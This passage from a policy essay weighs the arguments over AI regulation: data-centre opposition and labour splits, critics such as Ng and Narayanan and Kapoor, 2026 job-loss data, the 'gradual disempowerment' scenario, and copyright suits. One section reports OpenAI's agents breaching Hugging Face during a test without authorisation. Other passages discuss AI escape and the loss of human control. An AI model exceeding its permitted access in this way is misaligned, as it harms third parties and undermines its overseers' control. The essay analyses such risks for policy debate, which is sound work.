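Here an environmental group adopted the safety side's remedy, instead of the safety side adopting a construction ban. This counts against the prediction that allies with everyday concerns will always pull a campaign towards measures that do nothing about catastrophe. The safety side gained an experienced organisation with a list of supporters to mobilise, but it has not yet won a law. On 1 December, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) described Sanders and Casar as still pushing the bill, which goes much further than Amodei's proposals.

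A pause in AI development might give Food & Water Watch only part of what it wants. It would probably reduce demand for new data centres, but companies would still need many of them to run their existing models.

Its appeal to supporters also mixes different reasons together. It attributes the estimated 10 percent chance of extinction to "top AI scientists", although the figure it relies on is Hubinger's. It then accuses AI executives of reckless development and of ruining communities with "dirty AI data centers". A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that pollution is part of the evidence for the extinction risk, or that the bill would clean up the data centres.

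### Construction unions and office unions

Data centres have divided the labour movement, which might otherwise be united on AI. In Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), Ginny Hogan explains that data centres create jobs now while AI threatens to eliminate jobs later, and that the jobs created and the jobs threatened largely belong to different people.

Construction unions want the work of building data centres. Spending on data centres has more than quadrupled since 2020, and by one survey's estimate about a third of their construction is unionised, three times the rate for the construction industry as a whole. The main electricians' union, the IBEW, asked members in May 2026 to press Congress not to prohibit new data centres. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of 14 trades, has signed agreements with OpenAI, Meta and the investment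 firm BlackRock.

According to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026), national leaders of unions for office staff, flight attendants and nurses have called for limits on data centres, mostly to fight automation, surveillance and the use of AI against unions. Local unions of teachers, hotel staff and home care workers have joined them, often because tax breaks for data centres take money from public services. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reported in June that unions' dispute over data centres was approaching a possible turning point inside the AFL-CIO, the federation many of these unions belong to.

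This is a conflict of interest that better communication would not remove. An electrician loses work if a county bans construction, while an office worker may lose work if the county allows it. Don Slaiman, an IBEW officer near Washington, also argues that if unions refuse the jobs, companies will take them to states where unions are weaker.

Some construction workers disagree with the union's officers. Members of nine local unions told Labor Notes about poor conditions and having less power at work, and many worried about higher electricity bills or about making their union unpopular in the community. A few senior officers have begun to compromise. Fortune (2026) reports that Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, would rather have communities ask companies for what they need than give "a blunt 'no'". That could settle a dispute about bills or noise, but it would do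 little for a nurse who objects to the software that the data centre will run.

Safety advocates who join a campaign against data centres therefore have to take sides between groups of workers. Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, argues that people who truly expect a catastrophe should accept such sacrifices, much as a cancer patient accepts the side effects of chemotherapy. But the side effects are worth accepting because chemotherapy attacks the cancer. If a state's construction ban delays AI by only a few hours, as Narayanan estimated, safety advocates would anger the electricians for almost no reduction in risk. Hauser's argument is stronger for a measure that would slow frontier development substantially.

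### Separate reasons, shared slogans

One way to hold a broad campaign together is to require members to agree only on the demand. Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, told Transformer in late 2025 for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. In the same article, Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab says the climate movement stays coherent because its many factions all want to slow and reverse global heating. She wonders whether the groups concerned about AI could ever agree on a comparable goal.

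Groups with different concerns about AI can at least sign the same statement. The supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and an association of Christian leaders, alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. They can all share the goal of keeping humans in charge of AI, but that could mean control over a superintelligence to one signatory and control over a school's software to another. A legislator can learn from the declaration that many groups want limits on AI, but much less about which limits they want.

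*Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), from Fight for the Future, a group known for its campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, is more careful. In September the group's director, Evan Greer, asked for strict rules that would hold companies accountable for harm they had already done and prevent future harm. She took the executives' warnings seriously without having to trust them, and she did not present one kind of harm as proof of the other.

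Mixed campaigns therefore distort debate only in some ways. The campaigns for SB 1047 and against pre-emption brought in people with other concerns without changing what the safety side asked for. But Gusman's letter and Food & Water Watch's appeal both blurred the connection between a harm and its remedy, and a sceptical reader who noticed might trust the rest of the case less. McCoy's talk of symptoms and disease carries a similar risk, because someone who learns that a town's water supply is fine may conclude that the underlying problem isn't real either.

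The problem is greatest where public anger already has a single target. In *Construction's Data Center Gamble*, Erlich (2026) says people oppose data centres because of concerns about water, electricity, lost farmland, tax breaks and AI's effects, and that the September warnings about rogue models added to this opposition. That makes Masley's fear about construction bans more plausible, because one ban could seem to address all these concerns.

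A demand about AI models would at least avoid the dispute over construction jobs. The Iron Workers, a building union, supported SB 1047 in 2024, along with SAG-AFTRA and the service workers' union SEIU. The bill put duties on AI developers and did not stop anyone from building a data centre. Construction unions might feel differently about a long pause in training, which could eventually leave fewer data centres to build.

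## The case against new rules on AI development

Performers, environmental groups and people who fear extinction all want somebody to restrain the companies that build AI. Their opponents think that neither the risk of catastrophe nor the concerns about jobs, copyright, water and electricity justify limits on developing it. They usually combine several of these arguments:

- The benefits of faster AI outweigh the risks.
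- The law should deal with harmful uses and leave the models alone.
- China and other rivals would carry on if American companies stopped.
- Earlier technologies caused similar alarm, and most of it was exaggerated.

A person can accept one of these without the others, and some versions of them conflict.

### What a delay would cost

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, predicts in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI will give every child a patient tutor, help scientists make discoveries and speed up economic growth.

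He is right that delay can have victims, even if nobody can name them. Suppose AI will save a million lives a year through better medicine, and a law postpones this by one year. A million people will die who would have been saved. With about 8 billion people alive, the law would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent needs the delay to remove only about 1/800 of that risk. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will see only the million deaths. People therefore have to agree on the risk, as well as the benefits, to settle the question.

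The benefits may also depend less on the newest models than Andreessen implies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who oppose most limits on AI development, describe how slowly factories adapted to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station opened, electricity had barely raised productivity, because factory owners still had to redesign their buildings and production lines. If hospitals adopt AI as slowly, a law that delays the next model by two months will delay few cures.

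### Andrew Ng's letter

In spring 2026, Ng wrote in his newsletter about what he called the anti-AI coalition. He says in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects the honesty of people who sincerely believe AI may cause human extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. But he objects to organisations that survey the public to find whichever message turns people against AI. He cites a large British study as an example, and concludes from it that warnings of extinction have largely failed and that campaigners will turn to arguments about warfare, the environment, jobs and children.

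Ng finds AI-enabled warfare alarming, calls any job losses tragic and wants continued work on AI's environmental impact. But he thinks lobbyists, politicians and companies give one-sided accounts of these issues for their own benefit. He accuses big AI companies, for example, of exaggerating AI's dangers to block free open-source models that compete with their products.

Ng argues that exaggerating a technology's dangers can kill people. Oil companies spent years encouraging fear of nuclear power, he writes, and the energy sources used instead caused millions of premature deaths from air pollution. Ng fears a similar loss if overblown worries hold back AI. He thinks one badly designed state law could hold it back across the country and perhaps the world, so he supports the White House's proposal to pre-empt state limits on AI development. He would rather limit harmful applications, whether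 or not they use AI.

Ng considers the merits of arguments against AI, but he also asks whether the speaker's position is consistent. He is suspicious of people who promote whatever concern seems likely to sway the public at the time.

A speaker's motive should count for more when listeners can't check the claim. Anyone can look up how much water a data centre is allowed to use, and the answer is the same whoever raised the subject. But few people can examine an unreleased model at OpenAI, and everyone else has to rely on what those people say, so their motives matter.

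A speaker's bad motive can make their word worthless as evidence, but it does not make the claim false. Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true. If a campaigner would make the claim whether or not it was true, because it did well in a survey, hearing it should leave the listener's estimate at 20 percent. If she trusts another speaker to be four times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, hearing it from that speaker should raise her estimate to 50 percent. Neither speaker gives her a reason to go below 20 percent.

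In Ng's own example, the oil companies' motives explain why people heard so much about the dangers of nuclear power, but only comparing its death toll with those of other energy sources can show that the fear was excessive.

People can also change their arguments in good faith. Anthropic may have begun asking for more than disclosure laws because it changed its mind as the technology improved. A campaigner may start talking about jobs because she has started worrying about them. Ng has built businesses that teach AI and invest in it, but that does not make him wrong about data centres.

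### Earlier panics

Andreessen thinks fear of AI is a moral panic, meaning a wave of public fear far out of proportion to the danger. He says electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet also set off moral panics, but accepts that a panic can contain a real concern.

Lind (2026) argues in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with any threat from AI. He wants people to see AI as a tool with different uses in defence, commerce and medicine, each of which the law can handle separately. He also doubts that the industry can regulate itself, because self-regulation has mostly succeeded in industries that could do the public little harm.

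Lind cites President Trump and Lina Khan, who served under President Biden, as unlikely allies who both think existing law is enough. But in the post he quotes, Khan wrote that officials "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws". Her argument against neglecting existing laws is compatible with passing new ones.

A legislator can learn from a list of false alarms that people often fear new technology too much, but not whether they are doing so now. The list would also need to include cases where people worried too little. Cars are an example of both, since some early fears about them were silly, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that for decades nobody expected manufacturers to be responsible for safety.

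Examples of bad laws are more useful than examples of needless fear, and Narayanan and Kapoor give one in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages. It also proposed that all such software let officials read private communications, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his own encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

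The example of encryption software is a good warning against restricting a useful tool because some people will misuse it. It is less relevant to the risk of losing control of AI, since encryption software does not act on its own.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, over decades. They accept that it poses risks, and they think these risks, like its benefits, arise mainly when people deploy it.

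They illustrate this with phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. The criminal might ask a model to summarise an employee's public posts and then write a persuasive email. Either request could come from an honest marketing department, and the model has no access to the rest of the plan. Training it to refuse would block many legitimate users, while a determined criminal could split up the work to avoid suspicion. Email filters and safer browsers work better, and they also stop criminals who do not use AI. For engineered diseases, the equivalent is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials.

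The two call this approach resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download. They think nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and training costs keep falling. They argue it would also leave society depending on a few companies' models, so one flaw could affect everybody.

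They admit that the right policy depends partly on what AI turns out to be:

| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| More competition and freely available models | Helps, by spreading power and strengthening defenders | Could make AI harder to control |
| Licences to build or distribute powerful models | Harms, by concentrating the market | Might help to contain it |

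They recommend the measures in the first row whatever the future holds, and would pursue those in the second cautiously, ready to change course. Andreessen, by contrast, wants companies to build AI as fast and aggressively as they can.

The disagreement over everyday harms is even wider. Narayanan and Kapoor think inequality, surveillance and heavy job losses in particular occupations matter far more than catastrophe if AI is a normal technology. They want stronger safety nets, and suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. Their case against restricting development is compatible with a lot of other regulation.

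Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled whether it would. They think governments should likewise fund better evidence before restricting anyone's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. But astronomers could observe the asteroid without anyone's permission, whereas much of the evidence about frontier AI is inside the companies, so even a policy of gathering more evidence needs some rules on developers.

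### Harm before release

Limiting applications, as Ng prefers, would not address damage a model does before it has any. Underhill's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that policymakers should ask where a risk arises and whether a proposed rule addresses that point. In the Hugging Face breach, no customer had put a product to a harmful use, and the risk arose with the developer.

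A sceptic could reply that Hugging Face was free to sue and that OpenAI could afford to pay. That is a good answer for a breach of this size, but it fails for a harm larger than the developer's assets. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that stronger security would stop a rogue agent as well as a human hacker. That is true, and stronger security is worth paying for.

The incident is harder to reconcile with another part of their essay. They argue that organisations will make an AI system prove itself on minor tasks before giving it control over anything important, so a badly behaved one will fail early and its makers will redesign it. Early testing protects the public only if the developer can contain the system, and OpenAI's agents reached another company's computers during a test without anyone authorising them to.

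Their May essay answers Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, who accepts their view of the economy but thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government powers. Narayanan and Kapoor judge how extraordinary a measure is by three features:

1. It restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened.
2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
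3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order.

A licence requirement meant to stop terrorists from misusing a model has the first two features. A law against losing control of a model during training lacks the second, because the developer would be directly responsible for the harm. If Congress passed it in the usual way, it would have only the first feature, and the summer's incidents weaken the case that it has even that one. By their own standard, regulation is easier to justify for loss of control than for misuse, although they consider loss of control the more speculative danger.

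Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers do not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI, that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the federal government has done little to improve resilience. A supporter of restrictions could argue that resilience is therefore no substitute for them at present. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones, and that governments should use any such time to prepare.

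All of this assumes that defenders can keep up. Narayanan (2026) said in his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself. He thinks that people should take that possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In August he and Kapoor published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which they describe in their list of essays, *at a glance*, as early evidence from two case studies. Narayanan has continued to defend the framework since Coxon's resignation, including in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

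Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. That can be true even if AI cannot run a research project alone, because it can still do much of the work. But two case studies offer little reassurance about the next year. If AI takes over the rest of the research, Narayanan's own condition for rethinking the framework may be met, and a law that legislators start writing only then could come too late.

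### The administration's answer

David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to President Trump, said of the September warnings, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

AI companies do not need a new law to slow themselves down, and Anthropic has postponed a training run without one. But a company acting alone cannot slow its rivals, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break antitrust law.

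Other replies questioned motives. Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Vice President Vance said the companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). A company might ask for rules to hurt its competitors or because it fears what it is building, but neither motive would change what OpenAI's agents did.

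On 19 September Trump promised to "cherish" the industry and to catch wrongdoing with the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". The following week, according to Sinha (2026) in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, he told the United Nations that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever wins it "wins". Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limits because they doubt that AI will become an uncontrollable superintelligence. Trump also opposes limits, but he describes AI as powerful enough to decide which country wins, so a legislator cannot consistently rely on both arguments.

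House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted the country to stay ahead, but thought the companies should be accountable for what they create. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, cites Reuters for both remarks.

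Foreign reactions gave opponents of new rules some support. Hsiao reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But Amodei's essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, so Beijing's answer is weak evidence of how it would respond to a safety agreement without those terms.

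Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition forces countries to neglect safety. They argue that accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them, which is why countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe nuclear power stations. If an AI system escaped and spread across the internet, however, the harm would not fall mostly on one country. Such a system could also harm the country that built it, so building it first might not be an advantage.

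Foreign competition is a stronger objection to a long pause than to most of Amodei's principles. Companies can report incidents and let in outside evaluators without losing much time. His proposed wait before using each new model for research would delay them more. The AI Futures Project predicts a delay of two months, which is between a sixth and a third of the lead that Amodei thinks American companies have.

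## Whether job loss is a separate concern from safety

Narayanan and Kapoor think heavy job losses matter more than catastrophe if AI remains a normal technology. But if AI learned to do nearly all paid work, job loss might become a catastrophe. The safety argument excludes jobs because income support can replace lost wages later. That assumes people without jobs would still have enough influence to get and keep that support.

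### The American job market in late 2026

US unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, even though the economy lost 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected it to gain about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million people in a year. Some economists were alarmed, but Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the report was very strong because most people who want a job already have one.

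Few people are losing jobs, but employers are not hiring much either. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers laid off about 1.6 million people in September, or 1 percent of their workers, and that new claims for unemployment benefits were at a record low in early November. Economists at Goldman Sachs expect this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last about another year before AI has a larger effect.

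Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, a tiny part of the 1.6 million. The count leaves out jobs that companies stop filling, so Goldman separately estimates AI's overall effect on employment. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the bank had lowered this estimate from 16,000 jobs lost a month to 11,000, mainly because data centres were creating construction work. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and they do little to help a graphic designer who has lost her clients.

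The evidence that AI affects employment has grown. In December 2025, Goldman still found no relationship between AI exposure and employment across the whole economy (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Goldman found that industries that use more AI tend to have higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker job growth. The job losses are concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

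### When companies blame AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts announced job cuts each month and records the reasons employers give. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. In November the figure rose to 20,992, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of Challenger's report. The count depends heavily on when a few large companies make announcements, so these swings don't show that AI's usefulness changed from month to month. The count can also include jobs that won't be cut for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

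Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A firm that hired too many people or is losing customers might prefer to tell investors that it is automating. Cuts blamed on AI rose 160 percent in the first eleven months of 2026, while Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, found that total announced cuts fell 41 percent. Some of the rise may therefore come from companies relabeling cuts. But the comparison is inconclusive, because more than half of the fall in the total came from government, where cuts had been unusually high in 2025. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives a more useful check from Challenger and the data company Lightcast, which is whether a layoff plan that cites AI names the work AI is changing.

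A company can also cut staff to pay for AI that does not do their work. Lichtenberg reports that Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that companies are spending the money for particular jobs on AI, whether or not AI is taking over those jobs. The worker is out of a job either way, but jobs cut to fund an expensive investment programme might return when spending slows, which is less likely if software has taken over the tasks.

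Insurers and makers of consumer products, as well as technology firms, cited AI as a reason for layoffs in November, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Challenger said the companies were tying automation to long-term plans for how they would do the work. This makes the companies' claims more believable, though such plans are still only forecasts of what the software will be able to do.

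### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records don't depend on what companies say. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, split the occupations into five groups, and compared employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

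Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose about 10 percent in the other three. The study reports this as a 19 percent gap, because 89 percent of the starting level is 19 percent less than 110 percent of it. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment across all ages grew 4 percent in the most exposed group, compared with 6 percent overall.

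The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Young workers' employment did not show the same pattern in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13 percent and then 16 percent, using a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. The simple comparison gives 15 percent for July 2025 and 19 percent for June 2026, so measuring the increase from the earlier figures to 19 percent makes it look larger than it was.

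Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap, and three of their own checks are good reasons for caution:

- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates. When the researchers compared the most and least exposed groups, allowing for education cut the gap from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it fell from 19 points to 6, which could be chance. Graduates may have suffered for another reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, or AI may be especially good at what colleges teach.
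- **Earlier trends.** Young workers in exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic and then lost ground. They were roughly back to their old position by November 2022, but they kept falling behind for more than three years afterwards.
- **Other data.** Between 2022 and 2024, a large government survey showed a gap of about 2 points between the most and least exposed groups, compared with 13 in ADP's records. The survey result could also be chance.

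A temporary slump in technology hiring cannot easily explain the gap, which also appears when technology firms are excluded and kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI is probably making it harder for some young people to get a first job, but the 19 percent figure does not measure how many jobs AI has taken.

### Help for people who lose work

The usual remedies begin when someone loses a job or income:

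- **Notice.** Employers warn workers and local officials before a mass layoff. Federal law already requires most large American employers to give 60 days' notice, and a government could add a question about automation.
- **Insurance.** Unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage. Wage insurance helps people who have to take a worse-paid job. If a designer who earned $70,000 finds work at $50,000, a scheme that covers half the difference would pay her $10,000 a year, usually for a limited time.
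- **Retraining.** The government pays for people to learn another occupation.
- **Taxes and transfers.** The government taxes the companies or investors who gain from AI, or taxpayers generally, and pays people whose incomes fall.

Officials can run all of these programs without knowing which model an employer used or how its developer trained it. For most of them, officials also don't need to determine whether AI caused the job loss, since a family needs income whatever the cause. They would need to determine that for a tax on AI layoffs, and companies would soon stop mentioning AI in their layoff announcements.

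A limit on developing new models would be a poor substitute for this help. The Census Bureau finds that only a quarter of American workplaces use AI, so the rest could still adopt existing models even if developers never trained another. Slower progress would give people more time to adjust, but the AI Futures Project expects the longest initial wait in Amodei's proposals to delay the automation of white-collar work by only a few months. Most people need much longer than that to change careers.

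The remedies do have a serious gap. A graduate whom nobody hires gets no notice of a layoff and usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Retraining may not help her much either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI most easily replaces knowledge people can learn from books and courses, and complements knowledge that comes from experience. If they are right, another course would teach her more of what AI already does well, but she needs the experience of a junior job. Subsidies for apprenticeships or first jobs would help her more.

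Notice and insurance are more useful to older workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that the harm is greatest for workers aged 35 and over, and that finding another job takes about five weeks longer.

Many people may also need help at once. Joseph Briggs of Goldman estimates that up to 9 percent of workers could lose their jobs as the economy adapts to AI, mostly during downturns. Routine jobs such as clerical work were lost this way in several recessions since the early 1980s and never came back. Tax revenue also falls in a recession, so a government that waited for the layoffs before deciding how to pay for support would have less money to pay for it.

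Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Unemployment is still far below that, although most of the period is still to come. He has since suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Narayanan likewise expects people to spend more of their time checking and supervising. Both ideas hold only if people can still do some things better or more cheaply than AI.

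### How people could lose power along with their jobs

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what could happen if almost nothing is left. One of them is David Krueger, who blamed his own side for confusion over the word "safety". They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling:

1. People influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because they are needed. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
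2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, including management. Companies that keep humans in charge lose to those that do not. As people come to expect this, they and their employers invest less in human skills, which makes replacement easier still.
3. Wages, which have made up about 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century, become a much smaller part of the economy. Strikes lose their force, and businesses have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.
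4. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies instead of workers. They have less need for an educated or contented population, and automated police and surveillance can suppress protests without human officers who might refuse an order.
5. The losses reinforce one another. Companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, while AI produces more of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape what people believe.
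6. Eventually people may be unable to afford land, energy or food, even in a very rich economy, and have no means left of changing it.

People could become richer for much of this time. Suppose an economy produces $100 and workers receive $60. AI then triples output to $300, but workers' share falls to 25 percent. They now receive $75, more than before, but whoever owns or runs the AI controls the other three-quarters of the income. Kulveit and his co-authors call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can no longer meet their basic needs.

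This argument makes job loss a safety concern, because job loss would be a main cause of an existential catastrophe. Several other parts of the safety argument would also apply, since nobody could reverse the harm and no lawsuit would deter it. But the usual tests for dangerous AI would miss it, because every system could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

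When earlier machines destroyed jobs, people found new ones. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this to the machines taking over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and leaving people the more complex work around them. AI might do that work too. This is a good reason not to rely on history, but it is a prediction about what AI will be able to do, and the employment figures for 2026 cannot confirm it.

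People who lose their jobs could live on investments or government payments, but *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that this would make them dependent on the state when the state no longer needed them. Its example is oil-rich governments, which can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much and so have less reason to listen to them.

The example does not show that people who are not needed always lose their influence. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Neither case is a full test, because Norway still taxes wages and pensioners live in countries that depend on other people's work. But both suggest that strong institutions and the vote can protect people long after the economic reason for listening to them has weakened.

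Voters might also see the danger and stop it. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt this, because a country that restricted AI would lose wealth and military power to others that did not. Yet the same competition has not stopped countries from adopting expensive welfare programmes and labour laws, so it makes restraint harder but not impossible.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios that assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption may be too simple. Companies need paying customers and stable governments to finance ever larger data centres, and mass unemployment could threaten both. An interruption could give people time to respond, but it might come as a terrible economic or political crisis.

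These objections make the final steps much less certain than the early ones. If employers need people less, workers will almost certainly lose some bargaining power. Whether they lose all of it, permanently and in every country, depends on decisions that voters and governments have not yet made.

### What kind of rule would help?

Most of the remedies in *Gradual Disempowerment* deal with how people use AI. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems' ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to pay people and keep them involved in important industries. Kulveit and his co-authors expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries would have strong reasons to evade them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

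*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar view of where to act. It describes how widespread AI use could leave people unable to afford to survive, and concludes that much of this risk would be managed downstream, through how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Limits on training are therefore not always the obvious response to an existential danger.

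Someone who expects the downstream measures to fail could want to stop developers from building AI that can replace nearly everyone. This would need a very different rule from Amodei's, one that blocks even a safe, obedient model if it is too good at ordinary work. Such a rule would prevent many of AI's benefits along with the danger, so supporters would need strong evidence that the loss of bargaining power was real and would last.

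### Telling the two kinds of job loss apart

Markets can absorb job losses, in which case workers move to other jobs and can still demand decent pay by threatening to leave. They lose that bargaining power if displacement leaves them fewer and fewer jobs to move to. Both outcomes may begin with the same layoffs, but the figures for jobs and pay should diverge later.

| What to measure | If markets absorb the losses | If workers are losing bargaining power |
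|---|---|---|
| People who lose their jobs | Most find work at similar pay | Each new group takes longer, earns less or gives up looking |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Employment holds up | The gap among young workers spreads to older ones |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job | Recovers after a recession | Reaches a lower peak after each recession |
| Wages as a share of GDP | Stay near 60 percent | Keep falling in good years and bad |
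| Government revenue | Still comes largely from people's earnings and spending | Comes mostly from AI profits |

So far, the experienced workers in ADP's records seem to fit the middle column. Other figures are harder to interpret. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the share of American adults with a job at 59.3 percent, but an ageing population would lower that figure even without AI, so the share among people aged 25 to 54 is a better guide. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose 3 percent in the past year while prices rose 3.7 percent. With unemployment at 4 percent, workers would normally expect to do better. The gap could be an early sign of weak bargaining power, but prices have often risen faster than wages for other reasons.

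Rising wages would not rule out the danger either. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which wages grow as AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. A government that waited for wages to fall could have very little time to act.

Kulveit and his co-authors would therefore track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the number of major corporate decisions AI makes, and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Companies hold most of this information, and governments could require them to report it now, while wages still make up most of the economy.

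## Whether copyright law can do the work of AI regulation

An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator usually can't sue for the lost income, but she may have a claim against the developer for copying her pictures to build it. Copyright therefore gives some workers a way to sue AI companies, which a customer service agent lacks, and many have used it. Lee (2025), a law professor who tracks the American lawsuits, told a Senate committee in July 2025 that 44 were pending. By September 2026 Butterick, citing the same tracker, put the number at 142. Futerman hoped such lawsuits would also help restrain AI developers in general.

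### What copyright holders object to

Their objections concern different stages of developing and using a model. A developer first collects a vast amount of text, pictures or music, sometimes from pirate websites. To train the model, it makes more copies and converts them into numbers so that the model can learn patterns in them. Once people are using the model, it may reproduce passages from the originals, even if the developer bought them all, or produce new work that competes with them without copying any of their text.

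In an October 2026 brief, described in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), news publishers also object to systems that look up their articles to answer a user's question.

### Fair use and the main rulings

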